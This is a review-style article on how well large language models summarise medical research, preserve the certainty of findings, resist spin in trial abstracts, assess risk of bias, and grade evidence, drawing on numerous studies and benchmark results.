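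The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles that specialists had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew generalised conclusions. Compared with the specialists' summaries, those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

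Odds ratios can make a difference sound larger than it is. Odds are the number of texts with a feature divided by the number without it, so they grow very fast as the share with the feature approaches 100%. For Llama 3.3, the paper's odds ratio against the original abstracts is 39, but in the medical set 89 summaries had a generalised conclusion compared with 20 abstracts, about four and a half times as many. Journal Watch is also a demanding comparison because experts write it for other experts, and press officers might have done worse.

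Asking models for accuracy, by telling them not to "introduce any inaccuracies", roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the effect is like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. They also tried only one wording, which didn't mention scope, tense or certainty.

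Newer models generally did worse. Llama's count rose from 51 to 89 between versions, and OpenAI's models went from 34 to 50 to 65 before ChatGPT-4.5 fell to 41. The paper treats Claude as the exception and recommends it for summarising science, but Claude's count also rose, from 19 to 31 to 40. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 performed almost identically, yet the paper lists only ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralised significantly. The p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had no such tendency) was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Neither meets the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that the paper's methods section sets for this analysis.

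### Broader claims and more certain claims

Overgeneralisation and certainty inflation need different corrections. If a small trial of drug X enrolled only men under 60, "Drug X may protect anyone who has had a stroke" is suitably tentative but too broad, and an editor would fix it by restoring "men under 60". "Drug X prevents second strokes in men under 60" covers the right patients but is too certain, so the editor would restore "may".

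Overgeneralising a claim and misstating its certainty are separate errors, and a test for one can miss the other. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the overgeneralised claims still contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests". In *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already separated the two errors when they asked medical experts to check summaries of Cochrane reviews by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. They used "certainty illusion" for a summary that was more or less certain than its source, and "omitted attribute" for one that made the conclusion too broad by leaving out a detail, such as the subtype of dementia. *meta-pipe* (2026), an automated system for writing meta-analyses, also checks its drafts for the two errors separately.

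In one of the certainty illusions that Tang and colleagues described, the model's summary made moderate-certainty evidence sound low-quality. The evidence came from a review, which found that adding a procedure inside narrowed brain arteries to the usual medical treatment raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. Hedging more is not always safer, because understating the evidence for a harm makes a treatment look safer.

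The two errors are connected, because the same trial supports a broader claim less well. If a writer extends a result from men under 60 to all adults, the evidence becomes indirect for most of the people covered, so keeping the word "probably" overstates the certainty.

### Tests on newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty directly. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and a version of Gemini 3.1, rewrite single sentences. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or turned them into newspaper copy, and paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplified them for a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which.

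The table shows how often certainty changed in either direction, from the least to the most affected model.

| Task | Share of rewrites that changed certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewriting it as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrasing an X-ray sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplifying it for a patient | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one example, a report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause. People also inflate findings, and earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that this happens to about 30% of findings reported in the media.

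Many of these shifts are probably small, since readers often disagree about whether a sentence has become more certain. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judging model matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a reader.

Repeated paraphrasing can increase these shifts in certainty. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A finding could go through several rewrites if a model summarises a press release that another model drafted from an abstract.

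A low temperature isn't a dependable way to preserve the strength of evidence. In their 2025 study, Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible, because it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the likeliest next token, which has nearly the same effect, made models distort certainty more, mostly by overstating it. Both findings could be right, since Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad the conclusions of older models were, while Belem and colleagues measured certainty in newer ones.

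The most recent models can also err towards caution. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. GPT-4o softened 15% and retracted 0.2%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

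Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims, but that most of the added qualifications they checked contributed nothing useful for a careful reader.

None of the models added unsupported qualifications when the prompt asked only for polishing. When it asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. In the 2025 study, by contrast, most models made broader claims when asked for accuracy. The fields and tasks differ, so these results don't show that GPT-6 Astra would summarise a drug trial too cautiously. They do suggest that newer models may not err in the same direction as the 2025 models.

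### Repeating spin

All these tests treat the source text as correct, but a trial's abstract can itself overstate the results, which researchers call spin. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, describe three main types: reporting results misleadingly, such as by leaving out an outcome that didn't improve; drawing conclusions that the data don't support; and extending a result to patients the trial didn't study. They cite audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. A model that faithfully summarises such an abstract will repeat the spin.

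In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials. None of the trials had found a statistically significant difference in its primary outcome, the one it was mainly designed to test. Each pair was an abstract with spin and a version researchers had rewritten to remove it.

One of the trials compared two breast cancer treatments in 400 women. The disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with treatment A, but the interval around that estimate ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as the other treatment and slightly better on some measures. The rewritten version concluded that A was "not more effective".

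The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. On average, they rated it 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, the difference for clinicians and cancer researchers was 0.71 points. Every model was more affected than the human experts.

Part of that gap may exist because the two versions of each abstract report different facts. In the breast cancer example, the neutral version added death rates, which were slightly higher with treatment A, and the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly. A reader who responded only to the data would have some reason to rate the two versions differently. But in the human experiment, which used the same abstracts, experts who read a version with spin rated the treatments only slightly higher than those who read a neutral version.

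The models also seem to have passed the spin on when they simplified the abstracts, without clearly adding to it. All 22 models rewrote both versions of each abstract in plain language, and three models then rated the summaries. Summaries of the versions with spin scored 2.47 to 4.32 points higher for benefit, about the same gap as for the abstracts themselves. No patients rated the summaries, and the gap depended more on which model rated a summary than on which model wrote it, so the spin's effect on real readers is uncertain.

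Models can often recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts in Yun and colleagues, though the average across models was 67%. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model caught every case of spin in 60 test abstracts and wrongly flagged 9% of those without spin. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts. If its error rates stayed the same, the true share with spin would be about 39%.

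Even models that detected spin more than 80% of the time rated the treatment higher when they read the version with spin. With a prompt to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average gap in ratings fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points.

The effect was weaker on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. The gap started at 1.99 points and fell to 1.05 when the prompt included correct labels for spin, but labels the models had produced themselves made no difference. GPT-4o may have removed less of the spin than human editors would have, which would make the starting gap smaller.

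Models also judge trials more accurately when they see the results. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked OpenAI's models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary goal. The best model, o1, was right for 92% of trials when it saw only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when it saw the title and full abstract. It mistook ten failed trials for successes when it read only the conclusions, but not when it read the title and full abstract. Six of those ten conclusions didn't mention the primary outcome. Two others weren't spin, since they stated plainly which treatment had done better, but o1 had apparently mistaken the comparison treatment for the new one.

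Full abstracts may still give too strong an impression. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that one model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. Journals often charge for full articles, so a chatbot may have only the abstract.

More recent models also do well at judging whether a trial succeeded. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 classified 96% to 97% of cancer trials correctly from their abstracts. But GPT-5.2 classified 82% correctly from the title alone, and Gemini 3 Flash 88%. Some titles may hint at the result, and the models may have memorized well-known trials during training, so a high score on published trials doesn't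 prove that a model used the results in the abstract. Whether a trial met its goal also doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

### Leaving out known doubts

A model can also mislead by leaving out doubts that experts have already put on record. *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) looked for such omissions in answers about the 10 cancer drugs with the highest Medicare spending among those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2019 and 2022.

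FDA reviewers had recorded 38 uncertainties about the trials behind these 10 drugs. For nine of the drugs, they questioned whether the results would apply to patients outside the trial. They also raised doubts about biased measurement of outcomes and trials without a comparison group. The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked, and then whether anything about its effectiveness was uncertain.

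| Model | Uncertainties mentioned when asked how well the drug works | Uncertainties mentioned when asked what is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 of 38 (11%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 of 38 (8%) | 5 of 38 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 of 38 (8%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 38 (5%) | 5 of 38 (13%) |

The low scores for the question about how well a drug works are partly understandable, because a short answer for a patient can reasonably leave out some of a regulator's technical concerns. The scores for the question about uncertainty are harder to excuse, because even the best model missed 30 of the 38. Most of the models gave similar, non-specific warnings for every drug. For example, a warning that long-term effects are unknown could apply to almost any new drug, and a patient who read it wouldn't learn that the trial had no comparison group.

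FDA reviewers recorded their concerns at the time of approval, and later studies may have resolved some of them. An answer that left out a resolved concern would be correct but still lose a point. The test also used models from 2024 or earlier and did not give them the FDA documents, so it measured what they mentioned when asked a short question. A current chatbot that searches the FDA's website might do better.

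### Firm wording for weak recommendations

Guidelines allow a more exact test because many print a grade beside each piece of advice. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) used all 59 statements from four guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE). The guidelines cover removing growths from the bowel, following up afterwards, and caring for people with a family risk of bowel cancer.

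For each statement, the researchers wrote a short invented case and put it to GPT-5.2 through the ordinary ChatGPT website in December 2025. The prompt referred to current guidelines and asked, "what is the most appropriate management approach in this situation?" Three specialists scored each answer by majority vote on two yes-or-no measures. "Adherence" meant the advice matched the guideline. "Calibration" meant the firmness of the wording suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. An answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation would normally fail on calibration.

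GPT-5.2 usually gave the right advice, but its wording was often too firm.

| Statements | Advice matched the guideline | Wording suited the grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| 44 strong recommendations | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| 15 weak recommendations | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| 41 with high- or moderate-quality evidence | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| 18 with low-quality evidence | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

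Because 44 of the 59 recommendations were strong, a writer who used "should" every time would match the overall calibration figure of 74.6% if raters looked only at the strength of the recommendation. The weak recommendations are a better test of whether the wording follows the grade, and GPT-5.2 failed on two-thirds of them.

That rate is imprecise because it is based on only 15 weak recommendations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%. The interval for strong recommendations, about 73% to 94%, lies entirely above it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

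Maida and colleagues then resubmitted the same cases, this time instructing GPT-5.2 to "explicitly consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the supporting evidence" and to adjust its wording to match. The number of answers with suitable wording rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%), mainly because the model became less assertive about weak recommendations and low-quality evidence. Adherence rose from 54 to 57, a change small enough to be due to chance.

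This suggests that GPT-5.2 could often obtain the grades, from its training or by looking them up, but didn't reflect them in its wording unless prompted to. The result also helps explain why the accuracy prompt failed in the 2025 study. "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what to preserve, whereas the ESGE prompt named both properties that the raters would check.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers ran each prompt only once per case, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Random variation alone would be unlikely to produce a net gain of 12 answers, but repeated runs would show how reliably the new prompt works.

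A bigger concern is that the raters knew the grade of each recommendation. They needed it to judge the wording, but it could also have made them quicker to find fault with a firm sentence when the evidence was weak. They could probably recognise many answers to the second prompt as well, since a model told to consider the grades is likely to mention them. One of the three raters had also helped to write the cases. Their agreement was very high (kappa of 0.91), but raters who share an expectation can agree and still be biased. A fairer test would have one group rate how firm each answer sounds without seeing the grades, and then compare those ratings with the guideline.

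The calibration score also combines the strength of a recommendation with the quality of its evidence, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 overstated the advice, the evidence or both. The subgroup sizes imply that these two grades conflicted in 17 statements, with 10 strong recommendations resting on low-quality evidence and seven weak ones on better evidence. No single tone suits both grades in such cases, so a good answer would state them separately, for instance by writing "the panel strongly recommends this, although the evidence is weak".

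The published counts are inconsistent, so readers can't use them to work out whether the strength of recommendation or the quality of evidence caused the problem. The well-worded answers add up to 43 when divided by strength of recommendation and 45 when divided by quality of evidence, but the total is 44. The paper also reports that 31 of the 34 strong recommendations with high- or moderate-quality evidence had suitable wording. Subtracting to find the number of well-worded answers for weak recommendations with low-quality evidence gives minus one. An error of one or two answers would hardly change the contrast between 86% and 33%.

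The study covers one model and one specialty, and its invented cases closely follow the guideline statements. Real patients often have several conditions or fall between two recommendations. A panel had also already graded the evidence for every case, which isn't true of many clinical questions. For a new trial, or a question that no guideline covers, the model would have to judge the strength of the evidence itself.

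## Can models judge the strength of evidence when given the studies?

If no panel has graded the evidence, a model has to start from the studies and judge whether each trial's methods could have distorted the result, what the trials show together, and how certain that conclusion is. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so it helps to test each one separately.

Tayebi Arasteh found that models' stated grades were no better than chance, but he gave the models only the text of each claim. A person who saw only "Drug X halves the risk of a second stroke" couldn't reliably grade the evidence for it either. In the experiments below, models received the trial reports or their abstracts.

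### Judging one trial's risk of bias

Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that produces systematic reviews, publishes the standard checklists for judging a trial's risk of bias. The older one, RoB 1, has seven items, and raters mark each as low, unclear or high risk. Its 2019 successor, RoB 2, covers five domains: randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. Raters answer set questions in each domain, and a decision tree converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The trial then gets an overall rating on the same scale.

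In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) compared four models' ratings with published human ratings. They registered their plan in advance. The models used RoB 1 to rate 100 trials from Cochrane reviews and RoB 2 to rate another 100 from meta-analyses in four leading medical journals. Testing ran from March to May 2025, using model versions from April and May.

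The table gives each model's kappa, or agreement beyond chance. The last two columns are for RoB 2 only.

| Model | Kappa with humans, RoB 1 | Kappa with humans, RoB 2 | Kappa with its own second attempt | Share of trials with human-rated concerns that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 98% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 94% |
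| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 47% |

On RoB 2, every model's 95% confidence interval included zero. The models' answers also changed a good deal when a second researcher repeated the request in a new session.

Most of the models were too strict. o3, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 flagged nearly every trial that the human raters had doubts about, but they did so by finding at least some concerns in most trials. Only 31% to 50% of the trials that a model rated "high risk" had the same rating from the humans. Gemini had the highest kappa on RoB 2 but identified just 5% of the high-risk trials.

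Missing documents explain little of the models' low agreement with human raters. Raters need a trial's protocol to check whether researchers reported the outcomes they had planned, and the models failed to fetch public protocols even after identifying the registration number. Nyrhi and colleagues therefore used the human rating for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing and recalculated the overall ratings. Kappa stayed at about 0.05 for o3 and reached only 0.19 for DeepSeek V3.

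A smaller test shows where the strictness comes from. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) turned RoB 2's decision trees into written rules and had OpenAI's o3-mini-high apply them twice to each of 29 trials from Cochrane reviews. The testing ended in February 2025, though the paper came out in September 2026.

The model disagreed with Cochrane's reviewers about individual domains 74 times, and in 55 of those cases it had extracted the same facts as they had. Many of the disagreements depended on keywords. The model tended to answer "some concerns" if a report didn't use the words "allocation concealment", which means that nobody enrolling patients could foresee their assignment. Human reviewers inferred low risk from phrases such as "centralized randomization", because a central office normally keeps the assignments hidden.

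The model's overall ratings matched Cochrane's for 23 of the 29 trials in the first run and 25 in the second, after Lai and colleagues merged "some concerns" with "high risk". In nine of the ten errors, the model rated a trial as riskier than Cochrane did. It was less accurate on single domains, scoring 73.1% in the first run and 75.9% in the second. Answering "low risk" every time would have scored 78.6%, because Cochrane's reviewers had given that rating to 114 of the 145 domains.

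The paper's high kappa values, such as 0.86 for randomisation, measure agreement between the model's first and second runs. In that domain, the model agreed with Cochrane only 62.1% of the time, so it repeated most of its mistakes in the second run. Its kappa with Cochrane across all five domains, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.32 in the first run and 0.34 in the second.

Models can also err towards leniency. Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, used a customised GPT-4 in February 2024 to rate 36 trials of public health programmes for underserved communities. It rated five trials "high risk", compared with nine for the human team. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.05, barely above chance agreement. Readers therefore can't correct a model's ratings by assuming they are always one step too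 harsh.

### How much better are people?

Trained people also disagree on RoB 2 ratings. Nyrhi and colleagues cite a typical kappa of 0.15 to 0.20 between human reviewers, and the intervals for their models all overlap that range. When reviewers agree this little, even a perfect model would score badly against their ratings.

*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) compared trial ratings from o3, a panel of human raters, and review authors, who had rated the trials first.

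| Comparison | Median kappa across RoB 2 ratings |
|---|---|
| o3 and the new panel | 0.33 |
| Review authors and the new panel | 0.28 |
| o3 and the review authors | 0.14 |

The o3 model agreed with the panel about as well as the review authors did, but it agreed with the review authors much less than the panel did. This kappa gives partial credit for near misses and Nyrhi and colleagues' version doesn't, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

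The medians also don't show that humans did better on randomisation. The two human groups agreed fairly well with each other there (0.63), while o3's agreement was 0.43 with the panel and 0.26 with the review authors. On departures from the planned treatment, o3's agreement with both groups was close to chance. Lai and colleagues' model was also least consistent in that domain, and they cite evidence that people are too. Raters have to decide whether the trial estimates the effect of being assigned a treatment or of taking it, and a vague report can leave that unclear.

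A model's score can depend on which human raters it is compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), the models' answers matched Cochrane's published ratings on an average of 65.2% of domain judgements. The same answers matched those of a new team of experienced reviewers on 74.2%.

Results for older models are broadly similar. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025) found that a model released in 2023 had slight to fair agreement with Cochrane. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) found that a 2024 model's overall agreement was higher than that of some pairs of human reviewers, but clearly lower than that of the best pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

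Models do better on checklists with plainer questions. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment*, a language model checked the methods of systematic reviews against yes-or-no items. On every item, its best version was more than 80% accurate and had a kappa above 0.60. It is easier to establish whether a review lists its search terms than whether a 15% dropout rate could have changed the result.

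GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in these risk-of-bias tests and has the best score. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), its overall RoB 2 ratings had a kappa of 0.78 with human ratings, again with partial credit for near misses. o3-mini and the much older GPT-3.5 scored between 0.42 and 0.44.

That may be a large improvement, but GPT-3.5 did far better here than o3 did in Nyrhi and colleagues' test, which suggests that the trials, the prompt or the scoring made this test easier. Agreement was also only 0.27 to 0.31 on outcome measurement and 0.36 to 0.43 on selective reporting. GPT-5's advantage seems to lie mostly in the overall rating, which follows largely by rule from the domain ratings.

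GPT-5's score is also much higher than two groups of people usually achieve when compared with each other. The model might be more consistent than people are, or the human ratings in this test might have been unusually careful. The published ratings might also have been in its training data. Nyrhi and Lai both raise this possibility about their own results. Testing the model on trials that reviewers rated after its training ended would rule out this last explanation.

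### Drawing the conclusion that a set of studies supports

Reviewers rate individual trials so that they can judge what the trials show together. To test whether models can make that judgment, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues built MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024 (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2026).

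Three annotators turned each individual finding they took from the reviews' abstracts into a question with a fixed form: is this outcome higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another? They then collected the studies the reviewers had used for that finding. They kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. Models got the full text of a study if its licence allowed, and otherwise the abstract.

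The model had to choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the results but couldn't draw a conclusion. "Insufficient data" means no study had examined the question, or none had enough data to analyse.

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models. The table shows eight of them and, for some, their score when they had to answer from memory.

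| Model | Released | Accuracy with the studies | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 60.4% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs | January 2025 | 58.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 56.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 52.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 49.2% | not tested |
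| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 44.8% | not tested |
| Llama 3.0 70B | April 2024 | 36.8% | 11.6% |

The models did worse without the studies, which shows that they were using the studies and not just recalling the reviews. Extra medical training didn't help, and DeepSeek V3 did better than DeepSeek R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering.

Some of the low scores are due to formatting. The scoring program accepted only an exact match, and DeepSeek V3 lost a mark for putting the correct answer in bold type. Llama 4 Maverick, which often didn't follow the required format, rose from 44.8% to 63.2% when given three worked examples. But even among answers in the right format, the average model got only 58.1% right.

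Every model did badly when the correct answer was "uncertain effect". Models rarely chose it, although it was a listed option, and often answered "no difference" instead. GRADE's standard wording distinguishes the two. The models did somewhat better when the correct answer was "insufficient data", and best when one treatment was clearly superior.

One of these questions compared daily Covid testing in schools with ten days of self-isolation. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because test results were missing for many staff and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". None of the other models got the question right either.

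In another case, a trial reported that the drug doxepin significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The reviewers thought the trial's 12 patients were too few to support a conclusion. DeepSeek R1 accepted the claim and answered "lower", and again no model was correct.

Models also went wrong by counting how many studies found a significant effect instead of combining their results. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions, with an interval from 1% to 46% higher. Pooling can reveal an effect that each trial is too small to detect on its own.

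The opposite error also occurred. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" for a heart procedure meant to prevent strokes, because one of three trials had found a benefit in a secondary analysis. The reviewers had concluded there was no difference. Prompting a model to be more doubtful about all evidence would therefore correct some answers and make others wrong.

A few answers were better. One trial of 87 premature infants recorded two cases of a serious bowel disease in one group and none in the other. Only DeepSeek V3 gave the correct answer, "uncertain effect", and its stated reason was that so few cases couldn't settle the matter.

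### Does MedEvidence measure scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak findings. Models were more accurate when the GRADE certainty of the evidence was higher, partly because questions with the answer "uncertain effect", which models do badly on, are concentrated at the low grades.

They also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies individually pointed to the reviewers' conclusion and 41% when none did. This is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study pointed to. If a question has only one study, the model's reading of it largely determines both which group the question falls into and whether the model answers correctly. Two clinicians checked a sample of the model's judgements of individual studies and agreed with 74%.

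Asking models to be sceptical did not make them sceptical. A longer prompt told them to record each study's design and population and assign it a level of evidence. Weak models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The prompt's scale ranked studies mainly by design, much like the Oxford levels, so it did little to help models distinguish a precise randomised trial from a poor one. A prompt built around GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty would have been a better test.

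People probably do better than these models, but the human comparison is also too weak to establish this firmly. Three clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, at about ten minutes a question, and averaged 71.7%. Even if all 60 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 59% to 82%, which overlaps DeepSeek V3's interval of 56% to 68%. The kappa for agreement among the clinicians was 0.43.

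A bigger limitation for judging evidence strength is that the answers don't record how certain each finding is. The annotators coded both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower". A model could therefore get full marks on such questions without distinguishing the high-certainty finding from the low-certainty one.

### Assigning a GRADE level

To assign a GRADE level, a model has to use its judgements about single trials and about the whole set, then make further decisions, so errors in the earlier judgements can affect the grade. If a model wrongly finds serious flaws in four of the five large trials of drug X, it will lower high certainty to moderate and change "reduces the risk" to "probably reduces the risk".

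Much of the information is printed in the trial reports, but the reports can't supply the whole judgement.

| Reason to lower the grade | What a model can read | What raters must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | How researchers randomised patients, who knew the treatment, how many dropped out | Whether the flaws could have changed this outcome |
| Imprecision | Numbers of patients and events, the confidence interval | The smallest effect that matters |
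| Inconsistency | Each trial's result and interval | Whether the differences would change the conclusion |
| Indirectness | Who took part, the dose, the outcome measured | Whether the patients in question would respond differently |
| Publication bias | Trial sizes, funding, registrations without results | Whether missing results are likely and important |

The difference is clearest for imprecision. The five large trials of drug X found between 9 and 11 fewer strokes per 100 patients. If a panel thinks that preventing five strokes per 100 would justify the drug, the whole interval is above that threshold. If the drug is so unpleasant that patients would want it to prevent at least ten, the interval includes values on both sides of the threshold, which gives the panel a reason to lower the grade. A model can't determine which threshold to use from the trials alone.

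Indirectness depends on the question in the same way. Trials in people under 75 are direct evidence for a 60-year-old but indirect evidence for a 90-year-old. A model that hasn't been told which patient the panel had in mind may, for good reason, give a different grade than the panel did.

The available domain-by-domain results come from purpose-built software, not general chatbots. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review published in October 2026, describes two such tools. One, EvidenceGRADEr, is a classifier trained to predict human grades. Its F1 score was 0.74 overall, 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.31 for inconsistency. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

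The other tool was 97% accurate for imprecision, 90% for inconsistency and 73% for risk of bias. Its accuracy for inconsistency was much higher than the first tool's, but its task was easier because it used numbers that a program can look up. It judged imprecision from the number of participants and inconsistency from I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between trial results goes beyond chance.

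Such rules can miss what a rater would notice. A trial with 20,000 participants still gives an imprecise estimate of the effect on deaths if only three people died. I² can mislead too. In a Cochrane review of a cholera vaccine, two trials with 168,540 people in total had an I² of 95%, because one found a 76% reduction in cases and the other 45%. Both trials still showed a benefit, and the reviewers rated the evidence as moderate certainty.

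On 115 Cochrane reviews, this second tool gave the same overall grade as human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its agreement on the overall grade was therefore lower than its accuracy on the easily counted parts. The scoping review also reports a kappa of 0.69 with expert judgement for a Bayesian network, a statistical model that combines separate judgements through explicit probabilities. The tools were tested on different material, so these figures don't show which performs better.

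None of this shows how well a current general-purpose model would assign GRADE levels. A fair test would give the model the trial reports, the panel's question and the threshold for an important effect, then compare its ratings for each of the five reasons for downgrading evidence with those of two independent raters. Without the question and the threshold, the model could score low just because it guessed the panel's intentions wrongly.

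### How current are the results?

The tests lag well behind the models. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* tested 25 models. Its May 2025 preprint covered 24 of them, and the final version added only GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI released that August. In the risk-of-bias studies, the newest model tested was GPT-5, in one study, and the others used o3 or earlier models. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, both of which Liao and colleagues tested as editors of scientific papers.

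Newer models may well do better, as GPT-5's result suggests, but favourable reports need checking. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies in this field rarely described safeguards that others could verify. Testing newer models on the "uncertain effect" category of MedEvidence would be most useful, because every model tested so far has failed on it, and a model that can't identify when an effect is uncertain will overstate the evidence however carefully it reads each trial.

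## Do a model's hidden states hold a grade that it does not state?

A model that grades evidence badly when asked may still process well-supported and weakly supported claims differently. If it does, a probe trained on its hidden states could recover a grade that the model does not state. Tayebi Arasteh tested this on 22 models in a single-author preprint from June 2026. The typical probe graded about 47% of claims correctly, while the typical model's stated grades were correct for about 22%.

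He had some reason to expect a hidden grade, because earlier studies had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, even for models whose answers did not reliably separate them. But the strength of evidence is different from truth, and he says nobody had tested whether hidden states reveal it.

### The claims

Tayebi Arasteh used software to compile 45,134 claims from six public sources, with no manual checking. Four of the sources supplied the 20,611 graded claims.

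| Source | Claims | Median length | Example | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer | 19,870 | 22 words | "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" | Yes |
| Evidence Inference | 19,670 | 15 words | "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" | No |
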